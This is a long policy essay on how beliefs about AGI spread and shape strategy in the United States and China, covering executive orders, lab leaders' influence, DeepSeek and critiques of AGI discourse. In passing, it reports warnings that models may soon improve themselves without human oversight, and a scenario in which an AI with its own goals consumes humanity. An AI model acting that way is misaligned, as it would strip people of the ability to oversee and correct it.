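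A response to demonstrated hacking ability is the best-supported explanation for the changes of 2026 because it accounts for the timing, the agencies involved and most of the measures, while branding accounts for the name. Belief in approaching superintelligence is the weakest explanation so far, although some officials may well hold that belief, and it would also give them reason to want audits.

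### The definition that was due in November

The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Inside the Suits listed it as pending on 8 November, and Giella was still giving the old definition of AI on 6 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the text to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

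The definition of "Super Intelligence" could show whether the term means anything different from AI. If it sets a threshold, such as outperforming people at most cognitive work, most existing AI will fall outside it and agencies will need another word for those systems. If it repeats the definition of AI, only the name will have changed. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council. In it, he discussed growth, scientific discovery, testing, cybersecurity and the export of American technology, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The speech sounds more like a general AI policy than a basis for a threshold.

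Some members of Congress use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, promised that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for a model at or near superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with three House sponsors, one of them a Republican, would go further than anything the White House has proposed. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a company's models may improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In effect, the centre could forbid fully automated AI research. The bill would therefore regulate recursive self-improvement, whereas the June order mostly addressed hacking. Its emergency powers to stop a model would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months,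 which is a long time for anyone who expects self-improving AI soon.

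## How lab leaders and staff influence strategy

Few politicians can judge for themselves how close AGI is, so they depend on people who build or study AI. Those people can affect a state's aims by advising officials, moving between labs and government, deciding where money and scarce researchers go, and arguing in public.

Access is much easier to see than influence. A founder who meets a president has access, but has influence only if policy would have been different without the founder's involvement. Governments often invite people who already agree with them, so a meeting is weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger when officials who took part in a decision credit the founder with it, especially if other officials resisted the decision.

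### Advice in Beijing

In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a symposium on a draft of the government's annual work report. A Reuters profile, republished by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, treated the invitation as significant because Liang could share his opinions on government policy. But the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that guests also came from fields such as education, health and sports. One guest was unlikely to make a report about the whole country focus on AGI, and the March 2026 work report still didn't mention AGI.

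Liang met Xi Jinping a month later, at a televised meeting with entrepreneurs. State television showed him briefly, but the official readout didn't quote him, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). The executives who did speak included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. A news report on LexisNexis describes how the government later presented DeepSeek as a symbol of China's technical ability and resilience under American sanctions, which it could do without sharing Liang's goal.

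Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, is more likely to have influenced strategy. Qian reports that Zheng conceives of AGI as machines that not only process data but also sense and respond to their physical surroundings and to people. Three months after the briefing, he told China's main AI conference that a system should break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to refine its own behaviour. The leaders may well have heard some of these ideas at the briefing, but Xi's speech there put applications first and left out AGI. Eleven months after that speech, the five-year plan included AGI and embodied AI, but by then many other scientists had recommended them too.

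Qian also finds scientists' phrases in the plan, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. One example is "swarm intelligence", which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University discussed in a 2025 speech on AGI. The term was already a research heading in the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Another example is a 2024 proposal by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, to fuse generalist and specialist AI. The plan Qian examines promotes general-purpose and industry models side by side, which isn't quite the same.

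Most advice probably reaches Beijing through routine contact between companies and ministries. The writer Afra Wang interviewed H, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, for *Topology of "China AI"*. H said that ministries regularly ask companies for their opinions, and that any leading firm has a direct line to them. Outsiders rarely see these conversations, so the famous meetings may not show who has the most influence.

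H thinks DeepSeek's main effect was to raise confidence. Before its breakthrough, H said, everyone from the top leadership down believed that China's software was hopelessly backward, and several senior professors sounded "despairing". DeepSeek showed that a Chinese team could innovate in large language models, and it gave officials a domestic standard to plan around. This is one engineer's account, but it is plausible because a government is unlikely to spend much on a contest it expects to lose. Liang may have influenced strategy more by releasing a good model than by anything he told Li or Xi.

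### The Washington network

The best American evidence concerns the 2022 chip controls. Transformer, following WIRED, traces them to people whose careers overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office, naming Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. All three went on to advise the White House on technology. Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later worked on the National Security Commission on AI.

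The foundation then called Open Philanthropy funded much of the surrounding policy network. Besides CSET and RAND, it supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such a funder can influence policy without lobbying for a particular rule. If it pays for research and training over several years, some of the people it has supported will be available when an administration needs staff who understand chips.

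Chhabra was influential enough to overcome resistance inside the government. The Commerce Department wanted narrower restrictions than the White House did. Soon after Alan Estevez took charge of export controls at Commerce in 2022, he began hearing from White House officials. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a breakfast with Chhabra and Matheny. Several former officials later told WIRED that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to making the strategy happen, though former colleagues can exaggerate.

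Tarun Chhabra led the development of export-control policy while coordinating technology strategy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He then became head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports the controls. The order of events suggests that the company hired someone who already agreed with it. It does not show a laboratory steering the state, because Chhabra was not working for one when he developed the policy.

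Chhabra can still advise the government from his new position. The heading of USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), apparently prepared for a hearing, calls him a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and the text below gives his Anthropic job. Matheny now runs RAND, according to WIRED's *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*. Ideas from these institutions also reach the labs, and Dario Amodei has credited a RAND draft for part of his strategy towards China.

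When Donald Trump returned to office, a different network gained influence through the same channel, and the official view of AGI changed. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Krishnan dismissed predictions of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Anthropic kept recruiting people with government experience. Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council that included former senators and former leaders from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), joined the trust meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Tino Cuéllar, who has written with Matt Sheehan that AI itself is winning the AI race, rather than either country, joined to help steer Anthropic's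 work with governments. His recruitment suggests that the company doesn't choose such people only for their enthusiasm about beating China.

### Researchers who go back to China

In China, the clearest movement is of researchers between companies. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, says in CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) that his personal goal is to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, and Yang Zhilin worked at Meta and Google before founding Moonshot. CNBC concludes that these researchers are increasingly bringing the American vision home.

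They may bring a goal without the American way of pursuing it. Yao said the path forward in China was smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently, a view that would please an official in charge of AI+. He was speaking at a Tencent event that local authorities helped to organise, after opening remarks by a senior Beijing official. A researcher who sounds practical in such a setting may be adapting to the audience, the chip shortage, or both.

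Returning researchers also can't explain all of the Chinese interest in AGI. Liang said in 2024 that nobody who built DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas. His team was mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities and doctoral students on internships, yet DeepSeek had been pursuing AGI since it was founded.

### Liang's money

Liang could fund research through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, without a ministry's approval. High-Flyer announced its large-model project on 11 April 2023, before the Politburo referred to *tongyong rengong zhineng* at the end of that month. That May, in 暗涌Waves' interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could do next. Elsewhere in his early interviews, he said that he bought so many chips mainly out of curiosity and that there might be no commercial case for basic research.

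A much fuller account of his views leaked in July 2026. It is a 42-page transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May, made by software from a recording almost four hours long. The transcript doesn't separate the speakers and, according to a note at the beginning, may contain errors in names and numbers. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, the journalist 姚赟 (2026) reports searching for the audio and finding no public copy.

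DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but it is probably genuine. A Chinese newspaper reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript, and Bloomberg had already reported in May that Liang was telling investors about AGI and open source. Fortune (2026) adds that Liang suspended a new fundraising round after the leak, partly out of frustration with the online reports.

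According to the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang expects AI to progress from step-by-step reasoning to agents, then to continual learning, a "singularity", and finally embodied AI. By continual learning he means a model that keeps acquiring knowledge instead of stopping when its training ends. After that, he says, AI can develop its own next version.

Liang expects AI to improve itself first and work out robotics afterwards. This reverses the embodied route to AGI, in which a robot's experience helps produce general intelligence. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he calls world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He admits that his team doesn't yet know how to achieve continual learning. His plan is close to the American theory of recursive self-improvement, though he says DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the United States and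 trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power.

The way Liang runs DeepSeek suggests that he is sincere about AGI. He told investors that the company had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, and that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. He also led the company's first outside funding round, which raised $7 billion in total. According to Jiang and Chen, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, this keeps him in charge of the company's direction. An executive who talked about AGI only to impress investors would have put more emphasis on products the company could already sell.

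Liang's wealth sustains a serious AGI laboratory in a country whose government mostly asks for deployment, and Beijing can now choose to support it. But the state also influences DeepSeek. In a leaked meeting, Liang told investors that the company buys Huawei's chips mainly to support domestic hardware, even though it can "acquire some noncompliant chips". H says that Hangzhou's propaganda officials must approve the company's external communications. If so, the leaked remarks are better evidence of Liang's views than his public statements, although he still had to persuade the investors.

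Liang also said the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk thinks he exaggerated to assure investors that he would be careful with money. Even so, he evidently expected them to believe that Beijing might let the country's best-known AGI lab fail.

In America, a few companies' spending on AI is large enough to affect the whole economy. In an interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun recalled an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that data centres and AI produced 39% of American growth in 2025. Executives who can start or stop spending on that scale have some influence without having to persuade anyone.

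### Essays, speeches and a summit

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI would then speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence soon after. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize this, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted America to spend trillions of dollars on computing and energy, and predicted that its government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

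Aschenbrenner's essay circulated widely among people who work on AI policy, but its effect on policy is hard to find. Five months after it came out, the US-China commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. The essay may have influenced that recommendation, but Sam Altman had reportedly made the same comparison to officials in 2017. The chip controls came almost two years before the essay, and Trump's first AI advisers rejected its main premise. Investors responded more visibly, and the fund Aschenbrenner started afterwards reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

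Some of the essay's ideas reached the cabinet, perhaps by other routes. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said "it's all over" if America loses AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. If Sheehan's summary is accurate, Bessent takes superintelligence more seriously than most of his public remarks suggest. Sheehan added that nuclear security specialists find the argument very hard to accept, so Bessent may be listening to one group of experts and not another.

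In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu described AGI as inevitable and only a beginning. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* contains the full text. Wu said that AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting in the world, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He predicted that the resulting superintelligence would create "super scientists" able to work on medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

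In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), Afra Wang says Wu's speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Chinese founders had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators and the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Wu's speech therefore suggests that he no longer expected punishment for talking this way. For Beijing, tolerating such talk is a much smaller shift than changing its own aims.

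Wu was also selling cloud computing. He predicted that the world might have room for only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms, and presented Alibaba as one of them. The 380 billion yuan investment plan he mentioned was already several months old. He expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. Computing power would grow faster than that because chips are becoming more energy-efficient. But the plan would also suit a cloud company that simply expected a lot of business.

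Four months later, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that meeting existing delivery commitments used up "the vast majority of our compute", while American laboratories put a huge amount into next-generation research. He estimated the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and called that "very optimistic". His account suggests that Wu's talk of superintelligence had not freed much computing power for the people expected to build it.

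ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* shows laboratory leaders at the same summit publicly trying to influence the state. Tang Jie of Z.ai said the government could help give people like Lin more time for real innovation. The moderator, Li Guangmi, called for more capital and computing power for "China's AGI industry". Yao Shunyu thought China also lacked people willing to take very risky bets on new methods. If Beijing had already been running a large AGI programme, these people would probably have known about it and had less reason to ask for support.

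Officials who preferred practical uses could find equally prominent support. Robin Li of Baidu predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was predicting 2026. Ren Zhengfei, who also puts practical problems first, spoke at the meeting with Xi where Liang apparently did not. Ren's advice matches what the government was already doing, so he may have been invited because of the existing policy. His invitation therefore does not by itself show that he has more influence than Liang.

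American lab leaders have also argued for caution, with little effect so far. CNBC reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had warned that models were close to being able to improve themselves without human oversight, and had called for the industry to slow down or pause. The company's rivals say its warnings are meant to hold back competitors. No general pause followed, and Anthropic released a new flagship model in November. A draft bill in Congress would let the government limit how fast models improve, which is close to what Anthropic asked for, but there is no evidence that the warning led to the bill.

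### What the staff believe

Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading American laboratories off the record and at length. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, almost everyone said they had no idea. Whatever their politics, most expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years, and thought young people would suffer most.

People in the laboratories keep building AI for different reasons. Some are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, and some think it will arrive whatever they do. Others want to be rich enough to escape a "permanent underclass" of people whose work has lost its value. A smaller group doesn't much mind if AI ends up in charge. One man told Sun he worried about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning people, are "still running the show". Sun doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories, but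 she has heard it from influential figures and thinks it makes agreement on safety policy harder.

Sun interviewed friends and acquaintances as well as strangers and did not publish a count of their answers, so the size of each group is unknown. But the interviews show that "American labs believe in AGI" covers several different attitudes. A researcher who thinks AGI is inevitable may feel little need to beat China to it, and one who is indifferent to human control is unlikely to be working for American dominance.

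These attitudes affect strategy mainly by influencing what people choose to work on. Very few people can build frontier models, so it matters whether they choose to make AI safer or more powerful. Sun says that accelerationists (people who want technology to advance as fast as possible) have made "doomer" a low-status label in Silicon Valley, which discourages impressionable young people from cautious work. Technical safety research has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers. In Washington, she says, "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult against people who want regulation.

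Politicians may be paying more attention to voters than to researchers. When Sun visited Washington in February 2026, policymakers dismissed chatbots as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text without understanding them. By Sun's next visit in March, they were urgently looking for ideas because their constituents were worried.

### Refusing the government

Staff can also influence strategy by refusing to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees changed the company's policy but not the country's, since the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google dropped the promise in 2025.

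Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was a larger test because the company's leaders themselves refused to let the military use their models for every lawful purpose. They still supported some military uses of AI and cared about the race with China. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

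The administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's former senators, retired defence officials and well-connected trustee did not prevent it. At a CNAS event reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’*, Paul Scharre called the move a way to "enact retribution against the company". Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said that "we're going to regret this decision someday" but thought it was final. Both speakers hold positions at CNAS, whose chief executive, Richard Fontaine, is an Anthropic trustee, so neither was entirely disinterested.

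Anthropic regained some bargaining power when it built Mythos, because some officials wanted the model in their agencies despite the dispute.

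## How communities form beliefs about AGI

The executives, officials and investors who act on beliefs about AGI can check very little for themselves. They rely on colleagues, friends, newspapers and official documents, as people do for most of what they believe. So Americans and Chinese may think differently about AGI partly because they talk to different people.

Linguists call a group that shares texts, vocabulary and standards of argument a discourse community. Its members tend to share beliefs too, partly because their vocabulary makes some questions easier to ask than others. Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)* describes how the term "AGI" began in such a community. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it in 2002. Goertzel wanted a book title, a name for a new research community, and a way to set its work apart from "narrow" AI, which does only one task. He later held a conference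 on AGI, the term spread through online forums, and Legg co-founded DeepMind.

Sun thinks about 50 people are the source of the jargon, forecasts and risk scenarios that dominate American AI policy, though that figure is surely loose. Most of them belong to overlapping Bay Area subcultures: transhumanists, who want technology to overcome human limits; rationalists, who try to reason more accurately; and effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Saying "AGI" in English hints at the circles a speaker moves in. The Chinese term does this much less, because *tongyong* is an ordinary word that a city government can use in the name of a subsidy scheme.

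### Visions and promises

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, introduced the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. A founder's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people share it, institutions sustain it with budgets and rules, and leaders keep presenting it in public.

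China's AI+ initiative meets this definition easily. The State Council set its targets, and local governments such as Chongqing's copied them. AGI in America is a weaker case because the people who ran Donald Trump's AI policy in 2025 rejected it. It looks more like what Stephen Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision, a future that a small group close to the technology tries to persuade everyone else to accept.

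A vanguard vision can still attract a lot of investment. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about a technology affect what people do now. Suppose the head of a laboratory predicts AGI within five years. Investors who believe it pay for chips, and researchers who believe it leave more secure jobs. The money helps make the next model better, which makes the prediction more convincing to later investors. Rival firms that doubted the prediction may then feel they have to spend too. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, observe that a bold promise can quickly become a requirement in this way.

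The promise of AGI helped American companies, which were already richer than Chinese ones, to raise still more money. This makes the gap between American and Chinese spending harder to interpret. Money raised on a promise still can't achieve the impossible, as the failure of alchemists with rich patrons shows.

### Two essays by chief executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays written for the general public about what AI would do for humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

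Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for when a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that AI could cure most mental illness, double the human lifespan and secure the lasting victory of liberal democracy.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting people's choices as destiny. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next. He sums up years of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get it there sooner. These accounts make opponents of AGI seem to be resisting the course of history.

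A writer using "qualified acknowledgment" admits a risk but quickly gives it an optimistic reading. Altman, for example, accepts that AI will change jobs but adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.

"Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that people could hardly reach without firms like the writer's, but never saying that these firms are needed. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors, and Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice.

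The evidence for these moves is uneven. Amodei clearly exempts himself, but Barkett's only example of Altman doing so is a sentence about "extremely high-stakes challenges", in which Altman admits a risk but doesn't deny being a prophet. Indispensability is hard to disprove because Barkett infers it largely from what the essays leave out, and an essay full of the company's name would presumably have counted as well. Barkett also says that admissions of risk don't affect either argument. But Amodei lists five things that would slow down even a very intelligent AI, and these limits may have restrained his forecast a little. His main guess is that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, although he is open to much more.

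Barkett argues that rival firms with different attitudes to risk had reason to sound different, so their similarity probably comes partly from their shared position at the frontier of a barely regulated technology. A simpler explanation is that Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two men shared colleagues and years of argument, and members of the same discourse community often write alike.

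Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who is outside that community, also presented AGI as destiny in a 2025 speech, but he openly promoted his company's cloud business. So running a large AI company anywhere may well lead people to talk of destiny, as Barkett would expect, while not mentioning business may be a Californian habit. One speech is weak evidence, though, and Wu could have picked up the theme from Americans.

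Barkett acknowledges examining only two texts and having no evidence of how readers reacted to them. The study shows how two executives tried to spread a belief, but it can't show that they succeeded.

### Four national strategies

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied how governments write about AI. They read 14 strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all published between 2017 and 2020, and grouped the themes they found.

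All four governments describe AI in much the same way, as a historic change that nobody can stop and that other countries are already pursuing. They then say that the outcome is uncertain, so national leaders must take charge. Bareis and Katzenbach notice that this conclusion fits badly with the claim that AI is unstoppable, because a truly unstoppable force would leave leaders little to decide. The argument is still useful to a government because it justifies both moving quickly and being in control.

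The four governments wanted different things from AI, however.

| Country | Documents | What the government hoped AI would bring |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | Growth through free markets, better-off workers and continued national leadership |
| Germany | 3 | Stronger manufacturing, within ethical limits |
| France | 3 | Human progress, for example in medicine and clean transport |
| China | 3 | Better living standards and social order, with help from monitoring and early warning |

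China's 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition", so Chinese officials were describing AI in terms of national rivalry early on. This doesn't contradict Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls only the race to superintelligence a fiction. The American documents also don't fit well with the usual contrast between American ideology and Chinese pragmatism. The Pentagon's strategy warned about the consequences of a "failure to adopt AI", which is a worry about deployment.

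The study barely discusses AGI, and the documents it analyses predate ChatGPT. Its picture of China as mainly interested in social control depends on which passages one emphasises. The Chinese plan it draws on also describes AI as the "core driving force" of a new industrial transformation, and a reader who started with that passage would form a picture closer to the AI+ initiative. The American and Chinese documents are also different kinds of text. One American text summarises a White House meeting with industry, where officials had good reason to praise business, while the main Chinese one is a plan for the whole state.

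### San Francisco

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, told Thompson, in what he called "sort of a hot take", that the people building AI in the West believe they are making the future they read about in science fiction when they were young. His example is *The Player of Games* by Iain M. Banks, in which a man from a rich and tolerant civilisation beats the emperor of a ruthless one at the game on which the empire is built. Amodei begins his essay by promising to avoid "sci-fi baggage", but near the end he uses the same novel to argue that liberal values can win even in a ruthless contest.

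Lawfare reports a similar argument by the science writer Adam Becker. Long before ChatGPT, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky created a loosely shared vision of AI. In the hopeful version, people use AI to turn stars and even galaxies into resources. In the fearful one, an AI with its own goals uses up humanity. Their readers could disagree bitterly about whether AI would save or kill everyone and still agree that its arrival would be the most important event in history.

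This seems right about where the imagery came from, but it doesn't show that the novels caused the belief. Children who like computers may also like science fiction. Science fiction is popular in China too, where Liu Cixin's novels are bestsellers, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the countries.

Jasmine Sun describes how the belief spreads in person. During her first two years in San Francisco, she tried to shut out talk of the singularity, the point at which machines advance beyond human understanding. Then, "one by one", people she knew "started converting". A friend who was thinking of leaving finance for a frontier lab asked her whether AI would be revolutionary or "just a normal technology like the internet or phones". To him, another internet would be the modest outcome. But when Kyle Chan says that Chinese policymakers see AI as something like the internet, he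 means that their ambitions for it are very large.

Sun responded by asking friends to introduce her to the most AGI-pilled person they knew. She also collected key forum posts and research papers, and used AI models every day. In that essay she still didn't call herself a believer, but she had come to think that AI really mattered. Her new acquaintances and the models' performance both pushed her toward that view, so it is hard to tell, perhaps even for her, how much each contributed.

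### Washington

People in Washington's national security circles talk about "decisive strategic advantage". Matt Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China such an advantage, but he accepts that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both held back, but each has reason to push ahead whatever the other does.

People concerned with AI safety often tell Thompson that America should slow down but can't, because China won't. This argument depends on a claim about China, yet Thompson keeps meeting very intelligent people around the AI industry who begin, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…", and then defend American strategy by predicting what China will do. They have presumably learned these claims about China from one another.

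The meaning of AGI also shifts as people in these circles talk. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, followed the term through a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former AI adviser. AGI was first AI that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better, then "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", then a system able to do almost any cognitive task, and finally systems that can replace people in demanding jobs. Salvaggio complains that the last definition would cover a calculator. Two people can leave such a conversation thinking they agree about AGI far more than they do.

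### China

In China, the wording often comes from the country's leaders, and scientists who want money for AGI research have good reason to adopt it. Companies also help spread enthusiasm. Bareis and Katzenbach cite research on Chinese media which found that private firms dominated positive coverage of AI, much as they do in the West, but that the government promoted the technology more.

Chinese researchers' public statements therefore show what they can safely say more clearly than what they believe. When many of them use a phrase soon after the Politburo does, they may have changed their minds, or they may only be using it to win grants. A belief is better evidence of conviction if someone held it before it became official. By that standard, the work of scientists who studied embodied AI decades ago is stronger evidence than a company's entry in a provincial AGI contest in 2025.

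### Analysts of China

Western specialists on Chinese AI are a discourse community too. They read the same translations, appear on the same podcasts and quote one another, as the literature on this dispute shows. When Martin Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are AGI-pilled, he implies that his colleagues share a different view.

These scholars ask whether China is "AGI-pilled," a term from American slang. Analysts who look for American vocabulary in Chinese texts can miss AGI research that goes by another name. They can also misread a document about general-purpose models as referring to AGI, as the Jamestown Foundation did.

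Even in English, "AGI-pilled" has more than one meaning. ChinaTalk defines it as holding certain beliefs about the technology. Thompson uses it to mean putting significant money and computing power into building world-leading models that surpass human experts. A laboratory whose staff held those beliefs but had little money would be AGI-pilled by ChinaTalk's definition but not by Thompson's. Because Chinese laboratories are short of chips, this difference could explain some of the disagreement about whether they are AGI-pilled.

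Zilan Qian suspects that each country imagines AGI to suit its own resources, and warns that each may struggle to recognise what the other is building. The analysts may have the same problem, because they learned what AGI research looks like mostly by watching American companies.

### AGI as faith

Some critics, including one published by Perry World House, think belief in AGI resembles a religion more than a scientific forecast. Sun concludes that faith, field-building and "ingroup signaling" explain the term better than any technical milestone. When she asked a friend what AGI was, he said people would know it when they saw it. An engineer told her that asking about AGI was like asking when aliens would land. Even Amodei has called some of his peers' talk "quasi-religious".

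AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That is plausible, since anyone who warns that AI could end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. But a scientist who found a real danger would have to make much the same claim.

Critics who call AGI a faith may mean that believers behave like members of a church, with converts, sacred texts and a final day. Sun's account supports this, but people can organise themselves like a church around a true belief. Critics may also mean that believers would go on believing whatever happened. That would be a serious objection, but to support it, critics would need to show how believers responded to results that went against them, not just describe the group's rituals.

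Changing definitions of AGI are some evidence for the more serious charge. In 2002 Goertzel's definition required self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problems. OpenAI's definition requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work, and under its contract with Microsoft, AGI would reportedly be reached when OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits. Sun sees a long drift towards what companies can measure and achieve. If believers can keep weakening the definition, nobody can show that they were wrong about when AGI would arrive. But measurable criteria are easier to test than self-understanding, so the drift hasn't all been evasion.

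### AGI as a badly set goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues (2025), objects to AGI as a goal without relying on the comparison with religion. It argues that talk of AGI makes six traps worse.

A shared word gives researchers the illusion that they agree about what they are building. It encourages bad science, because almost any result can count as a step towards a vague goal. It also hides value judgements, since someone has to decide which abilities count as intelligence. In what the paper calls a "goal lottery", money, luck or the available hardware determines the field's aims, regardless of their merit. "Generality debt" builds up when people put off decisions in the hope that a general system will make them later. Salvaggio, a co-author, gives the example of using more energy now because AGI might solve climate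 change. The last trap is exclusion, and Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in a project meant to transform labour.

They recommend setting several specific goals instead of one vague one, pursuing more kinds of research, and giving more kinds of people a say. Chinese advocates of deployment could accept much of the first recommendation. For example, a target for finding pancreatic cancer in hospital scans is specific, and doctors can tell whether a system has met it.

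The history of AI only partly supports these critics. They mention that researchers neglected deep learning for decades while companies backed expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. In that case, those who conformed were wrong to doubt deep learning. The hardware lottery also turned out fairly well, because chips that happened to suit deep learning helped revive it. But the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from work on translation, which is the kind of specific goal the critics want, and it became one of the most general tools in computing.

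Their paper is also a position paper, so it argues that talk of AGI makes these problems worse but doesn't measure by how much. Benchmark-chasing and hype would probably exist without AGI.

Salvaggio adds that few students would train for a career building something they thought impossible, so AGI laboratories fill up with people who already believed in it. Agreement inside a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than the number of believers suggests. The same is true of critics, since people who find AGI absurd may be drawn to the departments that study hype.

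In early 2025, AI researchers outside the main laboratories held very different views from the laboratories' leaders. Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so his headline claim that most researchers didn't think AGI was imminent goes a little further than this result. Both groups could read the same published papers. Social influence may explain part of their disagreement, and so may the unreleased models that only the laboratories could see.

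### Doubters who changed their minds

A belief that spreads socially can still be true. Most people who accept that germs cause disease have never tested it, but rightly trust others who have. So even a perfect account of how belief in AGI spread from 50 people in the Bay Area to the rest of the industry wouldn't show whether AGI is near.

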